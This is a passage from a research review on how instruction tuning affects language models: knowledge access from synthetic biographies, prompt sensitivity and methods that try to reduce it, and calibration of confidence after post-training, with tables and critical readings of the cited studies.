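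Tuning doesn't seem to have added much knowledge of later events either. Luo and colleagues measured how badly each model predicted descriptions of events before and after its cutoff. If tuning had taught the models about the later events, the ratio of later to earlier error should have fallen. For talkie, the ratio was 1.41 before tuning and 1.42 afterwards. For TypewriterLM, it was 1.30 before and 1.30 or 1.32 afterwards, depending on the version.

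The help from modern models is harder to dismiss. Claude judged talkie's responses and talked to it at length, so talkie's conversational manner comes partly from Claude. TypewriterLM is better protected, but its rule on words doesn't restrict how a response is structured. A response using only words from 1880 can still open with a direct answer and then explain it tidily, as a modern chatbot would. Claude also wrote most of the small version's instructions, and a judge model decided which of the large version's examples to keep.

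This influence came in through tuning, however, and testing whether a base model without chats can learn to converse requires only that the chats come after pretraining. The influence would be a problem for a historian who wanted a faithful voice from 1913. The results do rule out the stronger claim that a model can become a good conversationalist from old reference works alone, because talkie's rating was only 2.0 when it had learned from nothing else.

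### Invented biographies

A synthetic experiment avoids most of these problems because the researchers wrote all the pretraining text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They generated six-sentence biographies of these people and pretrained small models only on the biographies, which contained no questions.

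The researchers next tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the same questions about the other half. To succeed, a model had to learn the question format in tuning and apply it to facts that it had met only in biographies. The results depended on how varied those biographies were:

| Pretraining text | Correct answers about the other half (%) |
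|---|---|
| One biography per person | 9.7 |
| One wording, with the sentences in five different orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, with the sentences in the same order | 41 |
| Five wordings, with the sentences shuffled | 96.6 |
| One biography per person, plus the questions about half of them | 86.6 |

When each person had only one biography, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly but failed to answer most questions about it. Larger models, longer pretraining and different tuning settings didn't solve the problem. Most of the few correct answers were birth dates, which the models got right about a third of the time. In these biographies, the birth date always came straight after the name.

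To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the models' internal states at different points in a biography. When a model had seen only one version of each biography, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on this date, in this city, who went to this university, works for Meta". A question gives only the person's name, so the model lacked the other details it needed.

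With five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could identify nearly every fact as soon as the model had read the name. The model couldn't rely on the order of the sentences, so it learned to connect each fact to the person. Tuning then only had to teach it what a question was asking for. Varied biographies for some people also helped with others who had only one, which suggests the models had learned a better general way of storing facts.

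This is the clearest evidence that tuning can teach a prompt style absent from pretraining. Pretraining included no questions, yet after tuning the best models answered almost all questions about people who weren't in the tuning data. The results also show that learning the style isn't enough, because a model may be able to recite a sentence containing a fact and still be unable to use the fact when the prompt takes a different form.

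The same mechanism could help explain why tuning let the vintage models use some of their knowledge but not the rest. Hundreds of old books describe the Battle of Waterloo in different words, so a model has many chances to connect the facts with the name. An obscure treaty might appear in only one book. Nobody has tested this on talkie or TypewriterLM, but researchers could by counting how often each event appears in the pretraining text and in how many different wordings.

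When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into pretraining, the model reached 86.6% accuracy with only one biography per person. They recommend including more instruction data in pretraining, as many developers now do. A modern base model may therefore store its facts in a form that suits questions in plain English, but those facts may be harder to reach from an invented notation.

Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had an easier task than a model given such a notation for the first time. The test questions used the same six forms as the tuning questions, with only the names changed. Like the markers in talkie's and TypewriterLM's chats, these forms were absent from pretraining but present in tuning. Testing the models on a new form, such as *Anya Briar Forger ∴ birth city ⇒ ▢*, would show whether they had learned to look up facts about a person in general or only in response to those six forms.

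## How much do small changes in a prompt alter the answer, and can training prevent it?

Small changes to a prompt can substantially alter a tuned model's answer. A new phrasing usually lowers accuracy by a few points, but the worst phrasing can score far below the best, and even a ban on commas can make a response much less detailed. Training on many phrasings reduces these differences but doesn't eliminate them. Nearly all of this research uses plain English, so it concerns prompts that are new to the tuning data, not prompt styles absent from pretraining.

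### Measuring prompt sensitivity

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's performance varies when the same request comes in different forms. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measures it as the standard deviation of a model's scores across $K$ instructions with the same meaning:

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(M_k - \bar{M}\right)^2}$$

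Here, $M_k$ is the model's score with the *k*-th instruction and $\bar{M}$ is its average score. In Choi's main test, the model had to label passages as relevant or irrelevant to a search query. Choi ranked 100 passages for each query by how much more probable the model found "Relevant" than "Irrelevant", and scored the order of the top ten on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten wordings of the instruction, Qwen3-1.7B got these scores:

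0.20, 0.27, 0.44, 0.40, 0.39, 0.29, 0.48, 0.42, 0.43, 0.44

The average is about 0.37 and $S$ is about 0.09. The lowest score came from a very short instruction that named the two labels and asked whether the passage answered the query. A longer version that spelled out the same decision scored 0.42. Qwen3-8B varied much less, with an $S$ of about 0.013.

Many studies instead report the gap between the best and worst prompts, which here is 0.28. The gap is easier to picture, but it tends to grow as researchers try more prompts, so gaps from different studies aren't directly comparable. Low sensitivity alone doesn't make a model good, since a model that scored zero with every wording would have a sensitivity of zero. Sensitivity matters most when two models are equally accurate. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) note in *POSIX* that people generally prefer the less sensitive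 of two such models, but that standard benchmarks ignore the difference.

### New phrasings and new formats

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, asked graduate students in language processing to write the instructions they would use for existing benchmarks. They collected 319 instructions for over 80 tasks, then compared them with instructions from each model's own tuning data. These are the average accuracies:

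| Model | Instructions from tuning (%) | New instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 57.3 | 54.2 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 61.4 | 59.2 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6 | 49.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | 44.1 | 38.5 |
| Alpaca-13B | 49.1 | 43.9 |

The drop was statistically significant for every model except T0++. The paper's text gives the average drop as over five points, but the figures in its table average 3.8. The drop depended heavily on the task. No model lost more than 2.2 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, while Alpaca-7B's accuracy at sorting texts into several categories fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. The drop was no smaller for larger versions of Flan-T5, up to 11 billion parameters, than for small ones.

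One result suggests these models relied more on familiar wording than on meaning. Flan-T5-11B did better on average with instructions for the wrong task, taken from its tuning data, than with correct instructions it hadn't trained on. In one example, the task was to identify the language of a sentence, and the wrong instruction was to name the category four words belonged to. However, the wrong instructions required the same output format, so the model could have worked out the real task from the question.

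Layout can matter even more than wording. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the format of prompts that contained a few solved examples, with changes like writing "ANSWER -" instead of "Answer:". The largest accuracy gap they found between formats was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. Some sensitivity remained with larger models, more solved examples or instruction tuning. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another, so a benchmark that uses a single format may favour some models by accident.

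The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less sensitive to prompt changes. Sensitivity fell sharply from the smallest to the largest of Choi's Qwen3 models. But *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* found slightly more variation in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat than in the 7-billion-parameter version, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. The larger model's best and worst prompts were about 45 points apart.

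### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

A model's score can change between prompts because it words the same answer differently. If it answers "Lima" to one prompt and "It's Lima, on the Pacific coast" to another, a program that accepts only the exact word would mark the longer answer wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the reported prompt sensitivity to how researchers score answers.

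In Choi's test of Qwen3-8B, the effect of tuning on sensitivity to prompt wording may have depended on how the answers were read. The model was tuned to judge whether products matched a search. When it wrote out its answers, its sensitivity rose from 0.012 to 0.014 or 0.017, depending on the training instruction. When Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels instead, sensitivity went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. Formatting errors can't explain the difference, because the model wrote a valid label 99.8% of the time. However, the changes are only a few thousandths and Choi gives no margin of error for them, so they may be due to chance.

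Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) found a larger difference in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, where they tuned base models and tested them on new tasks with many prompt templates. Their main score, Rouge-L, runs from 0 to 1. It is higher when the response contains more of the expected answer's words in order, and lower when it contains extra words. After ordinary tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.75 with the best template for each dataset and 0.42 with the worst. When they only checked which allowed answer had the highest probability under the model, its accuracy was 53% with the best templates and 46% with the worst.

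Ranking fixed options hides cases where the model would fail to answer, and when there are only two or three options, guessing keeps the worst score from falling very low. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the sensitivity in written answers is in how the model responds rather than which answer it ranks highest. Both kinds of sensitivity can leave a user with an unusable reply to an unusual prompt.

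### Why equivalent prompts don't converge

A model could in principle turn equivalent prompts into nearly the same internal state early on and then treat them alike. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, argue that language models do the opposite. They describe the model's state after reading a prompt as a list of numbers $h$, and compare two equivalent prompts with states $h_0$ and $h_1$. For small differences, the log probability of the correct answer $y$ can change by at most about

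$$\left|\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0)\right| \lesssim \lVert \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

The first factor on the right is how strongly the log probability responds to changes in the state, and the second is the distance between the two states. If that distance shrank towards zero, the two prompts would have to give nearly the same answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. An image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison mostly brought images of the same class closer together.

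A high upper limit means only that the answers can differ. The comparison with the classifier is also uneven. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's states to a length of 1 before measuring, which keeps any distance below 2, so the figure of 70 must come from unscaled states. Some of the growth could reflect longer lists of larger numbers in later layers. Liu and Chu also reduced sensitivity by forcing the two states to match at a chosen layer, but making the states identical should bring the outputs closer whatever caused the sensitivity. The models had at most 4 billion parameters. Some, such as GPT-2, had no instruction tuning, so this kind of sensitivity doesn't begin with tuning.

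### What happens when a prompt bans commas

Adding a small restriction to a prompt changes the request, so its effect isn't prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, but it tests how far a model's skill depends on a particular form of response. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave seven instruct models 40 questions, such as how vaccines work, and added one of eight restrictions. Some banned a punctuation mark, some banned lists or linking words like "however", and one banned the word "the". GPT-4o then compared each response with the same model's unrestricted response and rated how thoroughly both covered the topic.

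Every model's answers became less comprehensive, with average losses ranging from 17% for Mistral-7B to 48% for Qwen-2.5-7B. (The paper's headline range starts at 14% because a different judge rated Mistral's loss lower.) Size didn't help, since Llama-3.3-70B lost 35% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 26%. GPT-4o-mini, the one model whose weights aren't public, lost 31%. When asked to explain vaccines without the word "the", Qwen wrote a 55-word paragraph instead of the 402-word, seven-step answer it gave without that restriction.

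Ten people with graduate-level scientific training also rated responses from three of the models, without knowing which responses were restricted, and found losses of similar size. It is less clear how much information the models left out. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in the unrestricted responses and found only 49.8% of them in the restricted ones. But two unrestricted responses to the same question would also differ, and the researchers didn't measure by how much. When the restriction banned only lists, responses kept 89% of their length but 58% of the claims, so the models had probably replaced some of the missing claims with others.

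The restrictions had a larger effect than ordinary testing might show. When the judge rated each of Llama-3.1-8B's responses separately, the average quality loss was only 3.5%, compared with 23.4% when the same judge compared responses side by side. A short response can seem good until it is compared with a longer one. However, for the side-by-side comparison, the judge was instructed to reward examples and structured explanation, which favours long responses with lists.

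#### Base models under the same bans

The researchers gave three base models the same questions and restrictions. The table shows the average change in comprehensiveness over all eight restrictions, and the largest loss any single restriction caused in the base model.

| Model family | Instruct, average (%) | Base, average (%) | Base, largest loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −48 | +7 | −6 |
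| Llama-3.1-8B | −26 | −8 | −23 |
| Mistral-7B | −17 | −11 | −24 |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that base models show no systematic loss and that instruction tuning creates the fragility. Qwen's results support this well, because its base model improved under six of the eight restrictions. But Mistral's base model got worse under seven, and its average loss was not much smaller than the instruct model's, so its results don't support the conclusion.

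Base models may also lose less simply because they ignored the restriction. A ban on commas does not affect a model that keeps using them. The Llama and Qwen instruct models obeyed about 94% and 96% of the time, but the paper gives no such figures for base models. The fragility could also come from a later stage of post-training. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, one of the seven models, lost 38%, and researchers could test its published intermediate copies to find out at which stage the loss begins.

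#### Can the models do better?

To test whether the models could write full answers under a ban, the researchers had three of them answer freely and then revise their answers to follow the ban. They used ten questions and two bans, one on commas and one on the word "the". The table shows the length of the restricted responses as a share of the length of the unrestricted ones.

| Model | Answered under the ban (%) | Answered freely, then revised (%) |
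|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 96 |
| Mistral-7B | 52 | 91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13 | 59 |

The models could evidently write much longer answers without commas or "the". Commas were hardest for Qwen to avoid, and it recovered only 40% of its length without them. However, the test measured length, not quality, and the request to revise included an instruction to keep the answer comprehensive, which the original request lacked. Adding that instruction to the original request would show how much of the recovery came from revising and how much from the instruction.

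Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call the problem a failure of planning. They argue that tuning ties the model's skill to a few fixed response patterns, such as a friendly opening followed by headed steps, and that the model falls back on a minimal answer when a ban blocks a token these patterns need. As evidence of planning, they show that a simple classifier could predict a response's length from the model's internal state before the model wrote anything, explaining 51% to 94% of the variation. But most prompts in that test contained a ban, and bans shortened the responses. A classifier that only detected the ban would therefore predict length fairly well, and would do best for the models with the largest losses, as theirs did.

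The fixed-pattern explanation also fits the finding that telling Qwen only to skip openers such as "Certainly!" cut its average response from 448 words to 113. But a model could also have learned from its tuning data that people who add restrictions tend to want short, plain answers, which would produce the same losses without damaging its skill. Tuning a base model on long answers to restricted requests, then testing it on new restrictions, would help separate the two explanations.

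### Training on many phrasings

If tuning data contained many versions of each request, a model might learn to ignore the differences between them. Sadrieh and Štefánik tried several ways of doing this, tuning four base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 others. They used the T0 study's split between training and held-out tasks. Each dataset came with at least four templates. For example, one template presented a question about why someone couldn't see a cinema screen as an exercise, and another presented it as a request for help in choosing between two possible causes.

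Three of the methods differ only in how they arrange the templates into batches, the groups of examples from which the training software calculates each update. Two others add an extra term to the loss. These are the Rouge-L scores on the held-out tasks, averaged over the four models:

| Training | Average | Best template | Worst template | Gap, as share of average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base models) | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 128 |
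| One template per dataset | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 56 |
| All templates, shuffled | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 45 |
| All templates of an example in one batch | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 40 |
| One template per batch | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 42 |
| Consistency training | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 47 |
| Contrastive training | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 43 |

Ordinary tuning with one template per dataset made the models more sensitive to the choice of template in absolute terms, but less sensitive relative to their average score. The gap between the best and worst templates widened from 0.20 to 0.32, because the base models had done badly with almost every template. The average score more than tripled, and the gap more than halved as a share of it.

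Training on more templates mainly raised the worst scores. Sadrieh and Štefánik reported a remaining gap of 40% to 57% of performance across all the methods, with ordinary tuning at the top of that range. The small models gained most. With one template per batch, the worst-template score rose from 0.21 to 0.36 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.31 to 0.45 for Qwen3-0.6B. Training longer on a single template raised these scores much less, so the variety of templates mattered, not just the extra training. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, nearly every method that used several templates lowered the worst score, which was already fairly high.

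#### Conflicting updates

Sadrieh and Štefánik explain the differences between batches by looking at the weight updates. For every example in a batch, the software calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would improve the model's answer. It then averages these changes across the batch. If three templates of the same question would change one weight by +0.4, +0.3 and −0.4, the average is only +0.1 because the changes mostly cancel out.

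For 57% of the trained weights in Llama-3.2-1B and 64% in Llama-3.1-8B, at least two templates of the same example would have changed the weight in opposite directions. Averaging across templates cancelled nearly a fifth of the updates' size. Conflicts were most common in the early layers, which are closest to the wording of the prompt. Using only one template in each batch gave the best average score for both small models. Sadrieh and Štefánik think this method did well because it never averages conflicting templates in one update.

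Templates conflicted on 57% to 64% of the weights, which is much less than chance would predict. If five templates pushed each weight up or down at random, at least two would disagree on about 94% of the weights. Cancellation between templates also doesn't explain all the scores. Putting every template of an example in one batch should cause the most cancellation, yet for three of the four models this method's worst-template score was slightly higher than that of one template per batch. It did worse mainly on best-template scores. It also puts fewer different questions into each batch, which might explain the disadvantage even if the templates didn't conflict.

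#### Rewarding agreement between phrasings

Consistency training penalises the model for treating two phrasings differently. PPCL, the version that Sadrieh and Štefánik tested, adds the ordinary loss for both phrasings to a measure of how far apart the model's answer probabilities are. It made the Llama models more consistent on new examples of the training tasks. In Llama-3.2-1B, the difference between phrasings was 0.024, compared with 0.109 after ordinary tuning. On held-out tasks, however, the model was less consistent after consistency training (0.088) than after ordinary tuning (0.070).

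CoIN, the contrastive training method used in this study, pulls together the model's internal states for different phrasings of one request and pushes apart those for different requests. After training, the states grouped by request mainly when the researchers measured them at the end of the correct answer, where CoIN had applied its penalty. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to begin its response, CoIN's advantage was small for the Qwen models and absent for the Llama models. Phrasings of one request share the same answer in the training data, so the model may have learned to group the answers rather than the prompts.

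Both methods might do better with other settings, since the researchers took CoIN's settings from an earlier study without adjusting them. Sun and colleagues report steadier gains from a related approach, in which they added a few vectors to the prompt and trained them so that equivalent instructions produced similar internal states.

#### When the average hides the changes

Scores for whole datasets can miss changes in individual answers. Suppose a model gets seven out of ten questions right with each of two phrasings, but the three it misses are completely different each time. The scores are equal, although the model answers six of the ten questions correctly with only one phrasing.

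Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that sensitivity in the same four-model set-up came mainly from particular phrasings suiting particular examples. This accounted for 54% of the variation in results for individual examples, on average. No single phrasing was reliably best, so picking a good one for the whole dataset would leave much of the sensitivity in place.

The thesis also proposes a way to handle conflicting updates when templates share a batch. One version, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest changes, finds whether the remaining changes to each weight are larger in total upward or downward, and averages only the changes in that direction. In the example above, it would average +0.4 and +0.3, giving +0.35 instead of +0.1. A second version, Prompt-DARE, discards changes at random instead of by size. Both methods nearly halved the variation for individual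 examples with little loss of accuracy, but only when training adjusted all of a model's weights. Sadrieh and Štefánik trained their 8-billion-parameter models by adding small sets of new weights, which takes fewer computing resources, so the benefit may be limited to small models so far.

### Tuning with one fixed instruction

Developers often tune a model for one job with a single fixed instruction. Choi tested whether this makes the model more sensitive to other wordings. Choi started with instruct models, so the experiment measured the effect of further tuning. Each model was trained on 10,000 pairs of queries and passages, with either a short instruction or one that defined relevance in detail. Choi then tested it with ten wordings that weren't in the training data.

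| Model | $S$ before | $S$ after, short instruction | $S$ after, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Sensitivity fell by 67% to 71% in the smallest model and by 54% to 57% in the middle one, while both models' average scores rose. In the 8-billion-parameter model, neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the model was reliably less sensitive after training on the short instruction than on the other. Gemma-2-9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction, and Mistral-7B showed none.

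Practice with one wording made models better at handling others, yet unvaried prompts had made models ignore new names for the moves in Sokoban. Both results could arise because a model that always does one task can learn to do it without relying much on the instruction. Such a model would do well with any paraphrase, but badly if the instruction asked for something new. Choi's ten test instructions all meant the same thing, so the test couldn't show whether a model understood every wording or had learned to ignore them. Adding an instruction to swap the two labels would distinguish these cases.

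Prompt sensitivity has a weakness as a training goal. It rewards a model for giving the same answer to equivalent prompts, so a model that ignored the prompt altogether would get a perfect score. Sadrieh and Štefánik partly avoided this problem by testing on tasks the models hadn't trained on.

### Tuning on noisy instructions

Real prompts contain typing errors and missing words. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, added such noise to the tuning data. They took about 123,000 examples and damaged the instructions in six ways: removing common words such as "the", shuffling, deleting, replacing or inserting words, and adding misspellings. They left the responses and any accompanying text intact. The table shows accuracy on tests in which every instruction was noisy. MMLU tests knowledge, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

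| Base model | MMLU, untuned (%) | MMLU, clean tuning (%) | MMLU, noisy tuning (%) | BBH, untuned (%) | BBH, clean tuning (%) | BBH, noisy tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

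Noisy tuning usually helped, but by less than a point in most cases. The main exception was the smaller Qwen model on BBH, but the untuned model did better still, so noisy tuning undid only part of the harm from clean tuning. Noisy instructions lowered that model's BBH score far more, from 66.8% to 50.6% after clean tuning. The tests used the same six kinds of noise as the training, which should have made them easier for the models tuned on noise.

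Results on a third test, of school maths, are hard to interpret. The untuned Qwen-2.5-7B scored about 80% with clean instructions, 12.5% when a quarter of them were noisy and 42.7% when all of them were. The extra noise is unlikely to have improved the model's answers. The scores would make sense if the researchers' program had counted correct answers only for questions with noisy instructions, but the paper doesn't explain the pattern.

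In a smaller experiment in the study, Alajrami and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on instructions whose words they had completely shuffled. On clean tests, it did about as well as a copy tuned on the original instructions, with 62.3% against 60.9% on BBH. The model could often have inferred the task from the rest of the example. This result fits the evidence from response tuning that a model can learn to respond without seeing the instructions, and suggests that tuning on noise may do little to teach a model how to read noisy prompts.

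### Which changes could be absent from pretraining?

Choi, Sun and colleagues, and Sadrieh and Štefánik all chose test phrasings that were absent from the tuning data, but a pretraining corpus would contain many similar instructions. Sadrieh and Štefánik took their templates from a public 2022 collection, so the training data of newer models may include some of them word for word.

Formatting changes and noise come closer to being absent from pretraining. A particular combination of capitals, separators and spacing may never have occurred in the pretraining text, and a randomly shuffled instruction almost certainly didn't. But web pages use every common separator and are full of typing errors, so the model has been trained on text of this general kind. Most of the changes are mild, closer to new wording than to a new kind of task, and none introduced a marker that was new to the model.

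To check how unusual the responses required by the word bans were, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured the responses' perplexity under the base models. For Llama, the revised answers without commas or "the" had a perplexity of 2.0, compared with 1.8 for unrestricted answers. The figures were 2.8 and 1.9 for Mistral, and 5.1 and 2.0 for Qwen. These long answers were therefore only slightly less predictable than normal ones for Llama, but clearly less predictable for Qwen, which also recovered least when it revised its answers. Qwen's very short answers had an even higher perplexity, 5.6, so it didn't produce them because they were more likely under its base model. However, the unusual style was in the responses, while the prompts were in plain English.

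Researchers could extend Choi's method to a prompt style that was really absent from pretraining. They could keep the same passages and labels, write the instruction in ten English wordings and in a newly invented notation, and include a short key to the notation in every prompt. If tuning in English reduced the spread in scores among the English wordings but the notation still scored far lower, the benefits of tuning would be limited to styles the base model could already interpret.

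## Does tuning make models more certain than they should be?

A model that misreads an unusual prompt does less harm if its confidence also falls. Post-training seems to make this less likely because it usually makes models overconfident, most clearly in the probabilities they give to their answers. The confidence they state in words also rises, but it sometimes ends up closer to their accuracy because it was too low before. Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary English prompts, and none of the studies shows that its prompt styles were absent from pretraining.

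### Three measures of confidence

Answer probability comes straight from the model's calculations. In a multiple-choice question, it is the probability of the chosen letter. For a longer answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, researchers can multiply the probabilities of the tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low scores, so researchers often adjust for length. This measure also gives separate probabilities to different wordings of the same answer, such as "Lima" and "It's Lima".

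Measuring confidence by agreement across repeated samples avoids that problem. The researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and groups the replies by meaning. If 35 of 50 replies mean "Lima", the model's confidence in Lima is 70%.

Verbalised confidence is the confidence a model states when asked, such as "90%" or "very high". It is the only one of the three that chatbot users normally see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model can be well calibrated by one measure and badly by another.

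Expected calibration error (ECE) can be calculated from any of these measures. Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ groups with similar confidence, usually ten groups that each cover ten percentage points, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$. Suppose a model gives five answers with 90% confidence and five with 60%, and three in each group are right. Accuracy is 60% in both groups, so

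$$\mathrm{ECE} = \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.6 - 0.9| + \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.6 - 0.6| = 0.15,$$

or 15 percentage points. This model is overconfident, but ECE alone doesn't show that. If the first five answers had 30% confidence instead of 90%, the ECE would still be 0.15, although the model would be underconfident.

A confidence measure can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being useful. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (*Calibration Is Not Enough*, 2026) simulated a set of answers, half of them right, and gave every answer a confidence of 50%. The ECE was zero, but the confidence didn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the simulation, AUROC was 0.5, the same as guessing.

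Developers rarely publish these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. So the evidence comes mostly from outside researchers working with open models.

### Base models and their instruct versions

Most earlier comparisons tested base models with plain text and instruct models with a chat template, so either the training or the template could have caused the difference. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the two by testing six instruct models with and without their templates. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU, and confidence was the probability of the answer letter. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

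| Model | Base | Instruct, no template | Instruct, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

Post-training added 13.1 points to the average ECE and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy rose as well, by 3.7 points and then 1.1, so the instruct models were better at the questions and worse at judging their own answers. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but some of its figures are higher than that method allows and fit the chosen answer alone.)

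The instruct models were also much worse calibrated than their base versions when the prompt was plain text to continue, so overconfidence isn't confined to chats. The gap ranged from 2.3 points for the larger Llama model to 32 for the smaller Gemma model, and the larger model in each family had the lower ECE after post-training.

#### Doubt about the format

Base models are poorly calibrated in some prompt formats. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) tested early Llama models and their chat versions on seven multiple-choice tasks. When the prompt contained no solved examples and the answer was a bare letter, the base models were underconfident, giving little probability to starting a reply with any of the letters. Adding five solved examples fixed this, and the models' confidence then matched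 their accuracy well.

He and colleagues explain this by splitting an answer's probability into two parts, where $F$ is the format of the reply:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

Suppose a base model has a 20% chance of answering a multiple-choice question with a letter. When it does, it gives B a probability of 80%, and answers given that probability are right 80% of the time. The overall probability of B is then only 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, even though the model's choice between letters is perfectly calibrated. If tuning raised the chance of answering with a letter to 100% and changed nothing else, the probability of B would rise to 80%, matching how often such answers are right.

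Real post-training also changed the choice between the letters. The chat models were overconfident in every format in He and colleagues' main comparison, and solved examples barely improved their calibration.

When a prompt style is unfamiliar, a base model may give every answer a low probability, even if it strongly favors one answer over the others, because much of the probability goes to text that doesn't answer the question. Tuning could raise the answer probabilities just by making such text less likely, and researchers who compared those probabilities before and after tuning could mistake the increase for overconfidence. To avoid this, they would have to check how much total probability the base model gives to answers of any kind.

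### When stated confidence rises

Stated confidence can rise sharply without becoming less accurate. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, had three base models and their instruct versions choose answers on three multiple-choice tests, then asked for the probability that each answer was right. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, instruct (%) | Stated confidence, base (%) | Stated confidence, instruct (%) | ECE of stated confidence, base | ECE of stated confidence, instruct |
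|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82.2 | 82.2 | 49.2 | 90.4 | 33.0 | 8.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8 | 75.9 | 46.8 | 91.1 | 24.0 | 15.9 |
| MMLU | 64.1 | 68.4 | 48.2 | 91.8 | 16.6 | 23.7 |

On ARC-Easy, a test of school science, stated confidence nearly doubled after instruction tuning while accuracy stayed the same. Calibration improved because the base model's confidence had been far below its accuracy. On MMLU, confidence rose by about as much, but calibration got worse.

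The instruct model's average confidence was close to 91% on every test, regardless of difficulty. That is slightly too high when the model gets 82% of answers right, but much too high when it gets 68% right. If an unfamiliar prompt style lowered accuracy while stated confidence stayed near 91%, calibration would get worse, but nobody has tested this.

After tuning, the ECE of stated confidence improved in six of the nine combinations of model and test. The ECE of answer probability got worse in all nine, though for Llama on ARC-Easy it rose only from 8.0 to 8.5. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence also rose, but it remained underconfident on two of the tests. On MMLU, its average stated confidence (68.7%) was close to its accuracy (71.7%), but its ECE was 29.8 points because its confidence in particular answers was often too high or too low.

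Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked models for their confidence and found that every instruct model was worse calibrated than its base version. Their result probably differs from that of Proskurina and colleagues because their questions covered all four options, three of which were wrong, whereas Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model had chosen. A model that gives about 90% confidence to almost any answer will appear fairly well calibrated on its own choices and very badly calibrated on a set of mostly wrong answers.

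### Answers presented as the model's own

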